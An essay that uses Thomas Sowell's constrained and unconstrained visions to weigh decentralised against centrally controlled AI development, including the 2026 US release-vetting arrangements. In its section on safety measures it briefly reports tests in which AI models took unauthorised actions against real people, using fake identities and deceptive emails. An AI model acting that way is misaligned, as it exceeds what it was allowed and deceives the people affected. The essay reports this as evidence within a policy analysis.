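# Decentralised or Centrally Controlled AI Development, and the Argument from Constrained and Unconstrained Visions

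## Sowell's constrained and unconstrained visions

People who build, fund and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about who should decide how it develops. Some favour decentralised development, in which many independent companies, researchers and users each decide what to build, release and use. Others want central control, in which one public or private authority can make or veto these decisions for everyone. Many positions fall in between. The dispute is partly about technical facts and partly about how far anyone is fit to decide for other people, an old question in political thought. On that question, some defenders of open competition in AI have adopted terms from *A Conflict of Visions* (1987), in which Thomas Sowell, an American economist at the Hoover Institution, distinguished a "constrained" from an "unconstrained" vision of human beings. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen,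 for example, declared himself an adherent of the constrained vision in a 2023 manifesto. These defenders argue, roughly, that people have limited knowledge and virtue, so no one should hold wide discretion over others, and AI should therefore be developed by many competing parties.

Developers train a modern AI model by running large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Training takes a great deal of computing power, which in practice means large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached. Alignment is the work of getting a model to pursue what people intend it to pursue.

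### What Sowell means by a vision

Sowell noticed that the same people oppose each other on issues with no evident connection, such as military spending, drug laws and education, too often for it to be coincidence. He concluded that they start from different visions. He uses "vision" to mean a person's sense of how the world works before they have built any theory about it, something close to a hunch about what causes what. Hopes and moral ideals may grow out of a vision, but they are distinct from it. A theory works out what would follow if the hunch were right, and facts then count for or against the theory.

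Sowell argues that both camps put the common good first but disagree about human nature and about social cause and effect. If he is right, their disagreement is fundamentally factual, even though it sounds moral, and anyone who invokes the constrained vision is making a claim that evidence can support or undermine.

Sowell admits that he is dividing a continuum in two, and that nobody holds either vision in pure form. Almost every thinker mentions human limits somewhere, but a thinker belongs on the constrained side when the conclusions of their theory depend on those limits.

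### How the two visions differ

Sowell takes his main picture of constrained human nature from Adam Smith. In 1759 Smith imagined a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man expresses his sorrow, reflects on the uncertainty of life and sleeps soundly, although the prospect of losing his own little finger the next day would have kept him awake. Smith took this selfishness as given and asked how people nevertheless come to make sacrifices for one another. He pointed to honour and moral principle, which give people reasons of their own to behave well. In *The Wealth of Nations*, competition plays a similar role by leading merchants who pursue their own gain to benefit others without meaning to. Smith trusted competition rather than the merchants themselves, whom he suspected of plotting against the public whenever they met.

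William Godwin's *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793) is the clearest example of the unconstrained vision. Godwin conceded that people often act selfishly, but he thought they could learn to put a stranger's greater need above their own. He believed that rewards and punishments hinder this learning because they reinforce the selfishness they are meant to manage. He called intended benefit virtue, intended harm vice and unintended harm negligence, but he had no name for unintended benefit, which Sowell observes is central to Smith's economics. The Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician and philosopher, shared Godwin's belief that no one can set a limit to human improvement.

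These assumptions lead to different expectations of policy. If selfishness and ignorance are permanent, every remedy for a social evil has drawbacks, some of them new evils, and a good trade-off is the most anyone can hope for. For this reason Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman who attacked the French Revolution, considered prudence the first of the virtues. If selfishness and ignorance can be largely overcome, a solution becomes possible, by which Sowell means that the trade-off is no longer necessary because people willingly do what they once had to be pressured to do. The prospect of a solution can seem to justify great sacrifices along the way. Sowell finds the same contrast in the American and French revolutions. The framers of the American Constitution assumed that no one could safely hold unchecked power, so they set the branches of government against one another. Condorcet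 thought such checks were a needless burden. The French revolutionaries gave sweeping powers to those who spoke in the people's name, and when a leader turned out badly, they blamed him rather than the system, which they kept.

The two visions also differ on what knowledge is. For Godwin it meant what a person can state and defend in argument, which Sowell calls articulated rationality. On this view, educated people have more knowledge than others, so it makes sense for the few to guide the many. In the constrained vision, most knowledge is experience that nobody has put into words. It is contained in habits, skills, traditions and prices, and a social process can use it to produce sensible results that no participant could explain. Sowell's model of this systemic rationality is natural language, which no council designed and whose rules small children follow before anyone teaches them. Friedrich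 Hayek, the Austrian-born economist who is Sowell's chief modern example of the constrained vision, applied the same idea to economies. He argued that planners would need facts scattered among millions of people (the "knowledge problem"). Hayek granted that well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but he denied that this would give them the scattered facts as well.

Sowell illustrates the disagreement with a brilliant reformer, *y*, and an ordinary person of the same generation, *x*, who defends an inherited practice. Godwin compares their arguments, and *y* wins. Burke regards *x* as the spokesman of earlier generations, *a* through *w*, whose trials and errors shaped the practice, so he sees a contest between one person's reasoning and a long process of selection. He can admit that *y* is cleverer and still side with *x*. In a later passage, reproduced in Cafe Hayek's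 *Quotation of the Day* (2013), Sowell says that both visions try to place discretion where the knowledge is. They reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about where the knowledge is.

The two sides therefore judge institutions differently. Someone who thinks that capable people can foresee and produce good outcomes will judge an institution by its outcomes. Someone who doubts this will ask whether the process is sound, and accept much of what it produces. Sowell gives the example of a foot race. In the constrained vision, the result is just if the conditions are fair, even if the same runner wins every time.

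None of this is a defence of whatever exists. Smith and Burke both wanted to let the American colonies go, and both opposed slavery. Burke advised making changes in steps and watching the effect of each before taking the next.

### A case of theft

Criminal sentencing illustrates the two kinds of reasoning. Suppose a woman with two earlier convictions steals food from a shop, and the law sets a prison term for a third theft. The judge has good reason to think that if she goes to prison, she will lose her job and be more likely to steal again.

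A judge with the unconstrained vision has the whole case in front of him, which the legislators did not. Godwin wrote that an enlightened court would use no code but "the code of reason", since it is absurd for people to claim that they understood a case before it happened. The judge can see that the prescribed sentence will do harm, so he would knowingly commit an injustice by imposing it. He will also want to know why the defendant was hungry. As Sowell describes this vision, crime is what needs explaining, and the explanation usually lies in an institution that people could change.

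A judge with the constrained vision may agree with everything said about this defendant and still impose the sentence. He knows a lot about her but very little about the other people who will adjust their conduct to his decision, such as shopkeepers, people tempted to steal, and defendants in other courts. A known rule lets them predict what will happen, and each exception makes those predictions less reliable. Hayek held that a judge should apply the rules even when the results seem to him "wholly undesirable". The judge recognises the harm to the woman but accepts it for the sake of reliable rules. If the rule keeps producing such harm, the legislature has reason to amend it.

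The constrained judge follows the rule even when he thinks another outcome would be better. This does not necessarily make him harsher, because he would be just as bound by a lenient rule when he thought the thief in front of him deserved worse.

### The operational test and the hybrid cases

Contrasts like these are suggestive, but Sowell says they do not settle which vision a thinker holds. Planning commissions, for instance, make trade-offs but do not exemplify the constrained vision. So in his fifth chapter he gives a stricter test with two criteria, "the locus of discretion" (who holds the power to decide) and "the mode of discretion" (the process by which they exercise it).

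In the unconstrained vision, surrogates make decisions on society's behalf, deliberately and by explicit reasoning, for the common good. In the constrained vision, individuals decide for themselves and in their own interest, and the social result emerges from their interaction without anyone having chosen it. Authorities still exist, but mainly to preserve the framework within which others choose. A philosophy clearly belongs to one vision only if it fits that vision on both criteria, who decides and how. By this test, Sowell classes John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* as unconstrained, although its central theme is a trade-off between equality and material well-being. In Rawls, "society" makes that trade-off collectively, using principles that he derives by explicit argument.

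Sowell adds that the constrained vision is complete only when its limits apply to everybody, including the wisest thinker and the noblest leader. People who borrow his terms can easily overlook this condition. Someone who considers regulators too ignorant and self-interested to hold wide power, but exempts the heads of companies from the same suspicion, is not applying the constrained vision completely.

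Some important doctrines fail the test. Karl Marx explained the past much as Smith would have, as a process whose results nobody intended, and he thought capitalism had been necessary in its day. But he traced the constraints to material production, not human nature, so science and technology could loosen them until, under communism, people could shape society as they chose. Sowell calls this a hybrid, and considers it consistent because Marx moves from the constrained vision to the unconstrained one as the constraints loosen.

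Utilitarianism, the doctrine that policy should aim at the greatest good of the greatest number, is mixed in another way. Its founder, Jeremy Bentham, thought people were incurably selfish but able to design society rationally. He wanted government to arrange punishments and rewards so that selfish people would serve the general happiness, which puts him near the unconstrained side in law and politics. In economics, he trusted individuals to make their own bargains and criticised Smith for accepting legal limits on interest. His successor, John Stuart Mill, tended to state an unconstrained principle and then qualify it heavily. For example, Mill insisted that people make laws, which do not simply grow, but added that laws fail unless they suit the habits of those who live under them.

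### Dynamism and stasis

In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), Virginia Postrel, then the editor of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, instead divided people by how they feel about a future that nobody has planned. Dynamists welcome open-ended change through trial and error. Stasists want to control or prevent change, and she identified two kinds. Reactionaries hope to keep or restore some past order; her examples include the conservative politician Pat Buchanan and the technology critic Jeremy Rifkin. Technocrats, among whom she counted Al Gore and Ross Perot, accept change as long as it follows a plan.

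Postrel owed more to Hayek than to anyone else, so her scheme overlaps with Sowell's. Hayek holds the constrained vision in Sowell's scheme and is a dynamist in Postrel's, and the central planner is his opposite in both. The schemes differ over tradition. A follower of Burke who wants to hold back a new technology because it unsettles inherited ways of life reasons from the constrained vision, but Postrel would class him as a stasist, along with the planner he distrusts. Someone who expects free experiment to bring almost unlimited human improvement is a dynamist but shares Godwin's view of human nature.

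The difference matters when people apply these labels in arguments about AI. Enthusiasm for fast, unplanned experiment is a dynamist attitude, while people who hold the constrained vision respect tested processes and can also be quite cautious about untested things. Some of Postrel's reviewers thought dynamism was only libertarianism under a new name, and in 2022 she said she regretted not separating the two more clearly.

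### Whether the categories hold together

Kirkus Reviews' *A Conflict of Visions* complained that the book's conservative bias was plain from the start. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this sort of objection misses the mark, since Sowell does try to describe both sides fairly. His own objection, in an undated critical essay titled *Thomas Sowell's A Conflict of Visions*, goes to the structure. Sowell describes the visions broadly, by their view of human nature, and then defines them by locus and mode of discretion. Caplan argues that the description and the definition often sort the same thinker differently, and that Sowell switches between them. His main examples look like this:

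| Thinker | View of human nature | Who should decide | On what basis | Sowell's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Hobbes | Bleak; people respond to incentives, not moral appeals | A sovereign | Explicit reasoning | Constrained |
| William Godwin | Hopeful | Individuals, with no state | Explicit reasoning | Unconstrained |
| Condorcet | Hopeful | Individuals in a free market | Explicit reasoning | Unconstrained |
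| Oliver Wendell Holmes, American judge | Bleak | Legislatures, with wide power to regulate | Experience more than logic | Constrained |
| John Rawls | Modest; people need incentives | "Society" | Explicit reasoning | Unconstrained |

Hobbes is the most damaging case. His view of human beings was about as dark as any on Sowell's list, and he reasoned explicitly from it that one authority should rule. He therefore meets both criteria for the unconstrained vision while serving as a standard example of the constrained one. Godwin is nearly the reverse, since he believed in human goodness and wanted no government. On Godwin, Sowell answers that an individual who decides every question for the general good is in effect a surrogate for society, even when he decides only for himself. Caplan finds this unconvincing, and he seems to be right. If a private person acting conscientiously counts as a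 surrogate, then "locus" is no longer about who holds power over whom and becomes a second question about motives.

Caplan also objects that Sowell associates the constrained vision with strong national defence, although its distrust of concentrated power ought to extend to military leaders. He adds that respect for tradition conflicts with respect for individual discretion where central control is itself the tradition, as Sowell concedes it had become in the Soviet Union. Caplan suspects that Sowell generalised from the United States after the Second World War, where pessimists about human nature did tend to favour free markets. European conservatives were also pessimists, but for a long time they admired a powerful state. Caplan would rather classify people by whether they favour laissez-faire or government control, regardless of their deeper assumptions, since each policy has had supporters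 with all kinds of assumptions. He thinks that confidence in reason gives free markets their best support.

Arnold Kling, who wrote for the same economics blog as Caplan, replied at Econlib in July 2009. He agreed that the critique made a number of good points but defended the attention to underlying assumptions. Kling argued that nearly everyone supports markets while markets deliver what they want, and that their assumptions become apparent when a market produces a result that looks bad. People with the unconstrained vision then ask wise leaders to correct it, while people with the constrained vision hold back because they think those leaders are no wiser than anyone else and lack local and historical knowledge. Caplan's simpler scheme would classify both groups together until they disagreed over such a result.

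That is a fair defence of asking why people hold a position as well as which position they hold, but it does not deal with the thinkers in the table, whom Kling did not discuss. One of his own classifications has a similar problem. He supposed that Sowell would call libertarian anarchism unconstrained because it assumes that people are basically nice, but a reader answered that free-market anarchists do not assume this and rely instead on incentives that discourage bad behaviour. Hobbes is a harder problem because he wanted a sovereign even though he could have accepted Kling's point that the people in charge are no wiser than the rest. Sowell himself notes that Hobbes found little natural difference between one man and another.

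## What "decentralised", "market-driven" and "centrally controlled" mean for AI

Sowell's first test of a vision is who holds the power to decide. In AI that power comes in pieces, because a model passes through several decisions on its way from an idea to a user, and different people can hold each one. Five questions need separate answers:

- Who owns the developers? The owners may be shareholders, a state, a university or a charity.
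- Who may build a model, and do they need anyone's permission to try?
- Who may release it? This includes deciding when it leaves the developer and who gets it first.
- Who can use or alter it afterwards? With a closed model the developer keeps the weights, and customers reach the model through an app or an API, a connection that carries their requests to the developer's computers. The developer can refuse a customer, change the model or withdraw it. With open weights, it has no such hold over the copies on other people's machines.
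- Who holds the chips and data centres?

Someone who calls for decentralised AI may mean any of these, and deciding one does not decide the others. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) mentions an example. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with three senior colleagues to found an AI company called Discovery Loop. Google's parent, Alphabet, is one of the investors and is providing the computing for at least the first year. Discovery Loop can therefore choose its own research while relying on Dean's former employer for the computers to do it.

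### Markets, dispersal and coordination

Decentralised and centrally controlled development differ in how many parties make the decisions. Development is market-driven when private investment, prices and competition steer those decisions. A market can become concentrated without anyone planning it. If each generation of models costs much more than the last, firms drop out, and the survivors use their revenue to pay for the next generation. Development is then still market-driven, but only a few people make the decisions.

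AI development can also be decentralised without being market-driven. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) opens with projects that no market would have produced. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. The Swiss model depended on public resources, but the consortium has no power to stop anyone else from building a different one. A world with hundreds of such projects would be decentralised and largely outside the market.

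Coordination is different from central control. Suppose five laboratories agree that none will release a model until outsiders have tested it for dangerous abilities. Each gives up one freedom but still chooses its own research, customers and prices. This is still coordination even if the agreement is binding, with penalties for breaking it. It would become central control if some person or body gained the power to decide which models were acceptable, both for the five laboratories and for firms that never signed. People who object to a proposed agreement as central planning, or defend a central regulator as mere cooperation, overlook this difference.

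### Four hard cases

| Case | Who decides what to build | Who decides on release | Who can use or alter the model | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three private labs lead the field | Anyone, though few can afford the frontier | Each lab for itself | Customers, on the lab's terms | Concentrated market |
| A Chinese company publishes its weights | The company, as far as its government allows | The company, as far as its government allows | Anyone with suitable hardware | Decentralised use, concentrated building |
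| One firm has a monopoly | Depends on whether rivals can get chips and money | The firm | Customers, on the firm's terms | Market-driven; central control if the firm can shut rivals out |
| A state vets releases but owns nothing | Private firms | The state | Whoever gets access after the vetting | Private ownership, central control of release |

The present situation is close to the case of three labs. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the American labs with a clear lead. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts four substantive providers of closed models. This is a weak form of decentralisation rather than central control. No lab can veto another's release, and a customer refused by one can try another, but three or four companies are few enough for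 one government or one chip supplier to put pressure on all of them at once.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, illustrates the Chinese case. On 23 October 2026, the day the model appeared, Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that people could reach it only through an API and that Moonshot had promised the full weights by 4 November. Moonshot could cut off any user only until it published them. People who download the weights still depend on Moonshot. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data that the usual definition of open-source software would require for AI. People can run and retrain such a model, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch, and they have no say in whether it will have a successor.

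A monopoly is harder to classify because the word covers two situations. A company might have every customer simply because its model is the best, which gives it a great deal of influence but doesn't let it stop rivals from building a better one. If it also controlled something every rival needs, such as advanced chips, it could decide who else gets to build. It would then be a central authority even though no government had appointed it, so the definition of central control has to include private power.

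The opposite mistake is to treat private ownership as proof of decentralisation. If a state vets releases, investors still choose which models to fund and engineers still choose how to make them. But one authority can keep any model from the public, and developers will plan with its likely decision in mind.

### Who controls frontier AI at the end of 2026

Companies build nearly all the important AI models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, covers 95 "notable" models from 2025, chosen for technical advance, historical importance or citations. Companies made 87 of them (91.6%), companies and universities made five together, and academia alone made one. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, so three companies account for more than two-fifths of the list. By country, the United States had 50 models, China 30 and South Korea,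 in third place, five.

The list behind these figures is hand-picked and incomplete, and it counts minor and major releases equally. Anthropic, one of the three leading American labs, had only seven models on it. The count is good evidence that universities no longer build frontier models, but weaker evidence of which company has the most power.

Developers have also shared less of their work. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, developers offered 45 through an API, the most common method. They withheld the training code for 80 of the models, and only four came with fully open-source code. Stanford HAI adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data of several of their largest models, which makes it hard for outsiders to check safety claims.

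The supply of computing is even more concentrated. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold each year since 2022 and now equals that of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of this capacity, and Google and Amazon for much of the rest. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Industry also does the largest training runs. American models appear to have used more computing than Chinese ones, but this relies on estimates because the American labs do not report their figures.

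Nvidia and TSMC do not choose which models their customers train, so this kind of bottleneck is only a potential source of central control, which a government with power over either company could use. The labs dislike depending on so few suppliers. Nolan reports that Anthropic, which already gets computing from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, is hiring a team to design its own chips and was considering Samsung as a possible manufacturer. OpenAI unveiled a chip in June, developed with Broadcom, and Meta also has its own. If these efforts succeed, chip design will become less concentrated, although so far only very large companies have attempted it.

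Open-weight models have the opposite effect, and its size depends on how far they trail the closed ones. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag as the time open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The gap on its index was eight points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from data on how long a task models can complete. These measures differ and cover different periods, so it is reassuring that they roughly agree on a lag of three to four and a half months for the best open models.

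The gap between open and closed models changes with each release. Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index on the day it was released, ahead of three leading closed models at 53 and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The measured gap also excludes unreleased models. Nolan describes a talk in which OpenAI researchers said the company's agents were already testing one in May. Open developers are therefore further behind the best existing models than behind the best released ones, by an amount that outsiders cannot measure.

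Open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, so no closed lab can keep a particular ability to itself for long, provided someone keeps publishing weights. The developers who do so are now mostly Chinese. An American company that wants to modify a near-frontier model on its own machines can choose Moonshot's, about three months behind the best closed models on sale, or Amazon's, about six months behind. Although there are many open models, Interconnects describes adoption as "brutally concentrated" on a few of them.

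### How the US government came to vet releases

Until spring 2026, American labs decided for themselves who would get their newest models. That April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to a small group of partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The White House began work on an executive order, but President Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the text. According to PBS, he said he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way" of the American lead over China.

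Trump signed a version on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told officials to create a classified test of models' abilities in cyberattack and defence, and told the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together. Under a further clause, none of this authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

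Two details matter for control. The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, not before public release, and a writer at the legal site Just Security noticed that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long the partners' head start may last. The order also puts security agencies in charge. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the order leaves only a supporting role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's established centre for evaluating models.

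On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed compulsory export controls, which restrict what may go to foreign buyers, on two Anthropic models. These were Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use that Anthropic had launched three days earlier. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the dispute concerned a possible jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards that adversaries might exploit. The public lost access to both models. The administration lifted the controls at the end of the month, after weeks of negotiation.

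Next, on 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, offered it only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by a risk-advisory company, quotes OpenAI's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), also published on 26 June, treats the two episodes as confirming its writer's earlier prediction that the voluntary programme would really be involuntary pre-approval.

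In mid-July CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials had begun to decide which companies could have the newest models, citing two people familiar with the matter. Trump had ordered a clearinghouse in June to coordinate companies and operators of vital infrastructure as they shared the work of finding and fixing software flaws. One of CNBC's sources expected the clearinghouse to give the White House the power to approve who got access to new models, which would be central control. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, and told CNBC that all testing was "voluntary" and that the companies alone decided the timing and scope of their releases.

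The denial may be legally accurate but still misleading about the government's power. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argued that Anthropic could in theory have refused a White House request over Mythos, and that the government's leverage was the threat of a worse relationship. The threat became more concrete after 12 June. Every lab had seen the Commerce Department take a competitor's main product off the market within days of its launch, and Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate matter. OpenAI agreed to the next request. It may have agreed willingly, which outsiders can't determine, but officials still have power over companies that comply without a formal order. On this evidence, whatever officials called it, they had a working veto over the leading closed American models by July 2026.

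The framework was ready by its deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all commented on a draft. The White House went through the finished version with selected companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly from leaks, above all those in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. During the review, the models stay in high-security storage with detailed access logs, and even the developer's employees have limited use of them.

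Open-weight models are exempt (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Politico, 2026), which leaves a large gap. A lobbyist in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) considered the framework the wrong tool for Chinese models from the start because it relies on the developer's cooperation. Nolan found that open-weight developers disagree about whether the exemption helps them. They avoid a month's delay, but customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

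In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. Alina Maria Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) supported them, arguing that large labs can plan around rules that small and open-source developers have mostly not seen. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed on 10 September that the framework was still secret. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), on the legal site Lawfare, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, a phrase he had used in August for the liberal Center for American Progress. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, had already condemned the arrangement in much the same terms.

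"Licensing" describes the effect fairly well, but the procedure differs from ordinary licensing, in which applicants can usually read the conditions and appeal against a refusal. Here the threshold is classified and the framework is secret. Conner proposes instead that Congress grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review. The veto is also narrower than the word suggests, because it applies only to a handful of American companies when they release a model. Officials do not own those companies or choose what they train, and they have no comparable control over weights that a Chinese firm has already published.

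### What it would mean for one system to do better

Claims that decentralised AI is better or worse than centrally controlled AI need a standard of comparison. There are at least four, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

Politicians mention speed of progress most, though they often mean a country's lead over its rivals. When Moonshot released the original Kimi K3 in July, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, warned that America would lose the race if it got bogged down in its own rules. Progress and a national lead are different because a country can protect its lead by slowing everyone else down, which means the world as a whole gets better models later.

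How widely AI's benefits spread depends on price, language and hardware as well as the quality of the best model. According to Mozilla, the strongest open model in September scored three points below the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 60% as much. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a far smaller model that runs on a phone without a signal, and better frontier models might do little for them. A closed lab could also spread benefits widely by selling cheaply, while still making all the decisions itself.

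Safety covers accidents, deliberate misuse and the loss of human control over AI systems. It is the hardest of the four to measure. Nolan cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which recorded 19 unauthorised actions by two American models against real people and organisations during tests in July, including the use of fake identities and deceptive emails. The institute found these incidents through testing, so a country that tests less will report fewer and may look safer. The worst harms people fear have not happened, so a good record so far is limited evidence about them.

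Liberty includes the freedom to build, publish or use a model without asking permission. It also includes freedom from anyone's arbitrary power, including a company's power to cut off a customer without giving a reason. Someone who counts only the first kind will object to government vetting but not to a private monopoly, while someone who counts both will worry about either.

The June action against Anthropic looks different on each measure. For about two and a half weeks, it kept a leading model from the people who wanted to use it, which was a short delay to progress but a complete, if temporary, loss of benefits. It may have stopped an adversary from exploiting the flaw, or there may have been nothing to stop. It also subjected a company and its customers to a decision whose grounds they could not fully examine. Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the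 government was right, because they weigh safety and liberty differently. They might also be thinking of different periods, since the harm from a delay is visible within weeks, while nobody ever sees a catastrophe that the delay prevents.

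## Whether the constrained vision favours decentralised AI

Delay can also do harm that nobody sees, because people who die waiting for a cure never learn that it could have come sooner. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die whom an AI could have saved "is a form of murder". Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so he profits when technology companies grow.

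Its economics comes largely from Smith and Hayek. Andreessen holds that the people closest to a purchase have the information that matters, and that a central planner has none of it. Sellers who misjudge their customers either learn or go out of business, so markets work even when the people in them are neither perfect nor well-meaning. Under the heading "Not Utopia, But Close Enough", he says he holds Sowell's constrained vision, which he takes to mean accepting people as they are, testing ideas against experience and letting people choose for themselves. He contrasts this with "the Unconstrained Vision of Utopia, Communism, and Expertise". He also lists the unconstrained vision among his enemies, along with central planning, monopolies and the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a technology until they have good evidence that it is safe.

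"Expertise" belongs on that list if it means authority over decisions that depend on scattered facts. "Communism" fits less well, since Sowell classified Marx as a hybrid of the two visions.

The passage on Sowell does not mention AI, and Andreessen never explains how he gets from human limits to a policy on AI. The missing steps are probably something like these:

1. People remain limited in knowledge and virtue, and this includes officials and engineers.
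2. Central control puts large decisions in the hands of a few such people and delays the correction of their mistakes.
3. When many people choose for themselves under competition, they find and correct mistakes at a tolerable cost.
4. AI development resembles the cases in which this has held.

If all four premises are true, there is a good case that AI will develop better with many competing decision-makers than under one authority. But only premise 1 is about human nature. The others are about institutions and a technology. A person can accept the first and reject the rest, as Hobbes more or less did.

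### What would support premises 2 to 4

The way to test premise 2 is to compare how long regulators and companies take to notice and reverse similar mistakes. Examples of foolish regulators are not enough, because companies make foolish decisions too. Central bodies are sometimes quick to reverse a decision. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models within three weeks, but Anthropic is a large company with the means to negotiate, and a small developer might have waited longer.

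The evidence for premise 3 is the history of technologies that developed with little supervision. It matters who was harmed by the mistakes and whether those people could have stopped them. The word "tolerable" also has to apply to the worst mistake as well as the usual one. The way markets dealt with ten thousand failed phone apps is almost no evidence of how they would deal with one product that could start an epidemic.

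Premise 4 depends on whether AI failures show up early and stay local, whether anyone can undo them, whether customers can tell a good model from a bad one, and whether the developer bears the losses when things go wrong. These conditions may hold for some decisions and not others. A firm that picks a poor coding assistant can replace it next month, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot get them back. So the argument could be sound for choosing an assistant but fail for releasing weights, and it is a mistake to accept or reject it for AI as a whole.

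### How limited people are

The policy analyst Dean Ball argues from the limits of knowledge more carefully than Andreessen does. In Hyperdimensional's *On Technological Destiny*, he disagrees with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who had said of AI's direction that "we are the decisionmakers". Ball responds with the history of electricity. Many houses once had dark red or green walls, partly to hide the soot from kerosene lamps, and electric light allowed people to paint them white. Factories no longer had to keep the machines that used the most power close to a steam engine. Together with better lighting, this made possible the assembly line, which reduced the skill that factory work required. Nobody foresaw these changes. Ball concludes that humanity has no helmsman, no "we" that can choose a destination. He quotes the philosopher Michael Oakeshott, who wrote that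 people who try to govern this way turn "a private dream into a public and compulsory manner of living". Ball wants the state to be an umpire that enforces a few predictable rules.

His examples are good evidence that nobody can foresee what a general-purpose technology will do to society, but weaker evidence that nobody can foresee any particular harm. An electrician in 1900 could not have predicted white walls, but he knew that badly insulated wires start fires, and an umpire can have a rule about insulation without deciding how electricity will change the country. Ball seems to accept something like this. According to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*, he says he opposes almost all AI regulation, and he wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Yet in 2026 he joined Ben Buchanan, his counterpart under President Biden, in calling for "appropriate guardrails",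 above all against catastrophic risks, and some of his former allies called him a turncoat.

Hardly anyone in this dispute thinks people are virtuous enough to trust with unchecked power. Andreessen says that markets can do without good intentions and adds, "have you met people?" The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, complains that the laboratories are not taking the danger seriously. Both are applying premise 1, Andreessen to officials and MIRI to engineers. The premise is almost certainly true in this modest form, but because it is so modest, it does little to distinguish the two sides.

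Sowell's own version is stronger, because he describes the limits as permanent. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing and one of Andreessen's patron saints, rejects that claim. Quillette's *The Unconstrained Vision of David Deutsch* places him at both ends of Sowell's spectrum. Deutsch holds that people can bring about anything the laws of physics do not forbid, once they know how, and that all evils come from insufficient knowledge. He dislikes research on cognitive bias because he thinks it underrates people's power to correct their errors. He has called the idea of a human nature the wrong way to explain human beings. He names Godwin as a major influence, but adds that Godwin "completely misunderstood economics".

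This is about as unconstrained as a view can be, but Deutsch takes his account of how knowledge grows from Karl Popper, a friend and ally of Hayek. On this account, people guess, criticise the guesses and discard those that fail, and no authority can certify a guess in advance. Much like Hayek, Popper also thought that traditions and institutions contain knowledge. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch follows Popper in judging a system of government by how easily people can detect bad rulers and policies and remove them without violence. He therefore opposes giving any authority the last word, although he expects human beings to improve without limit.

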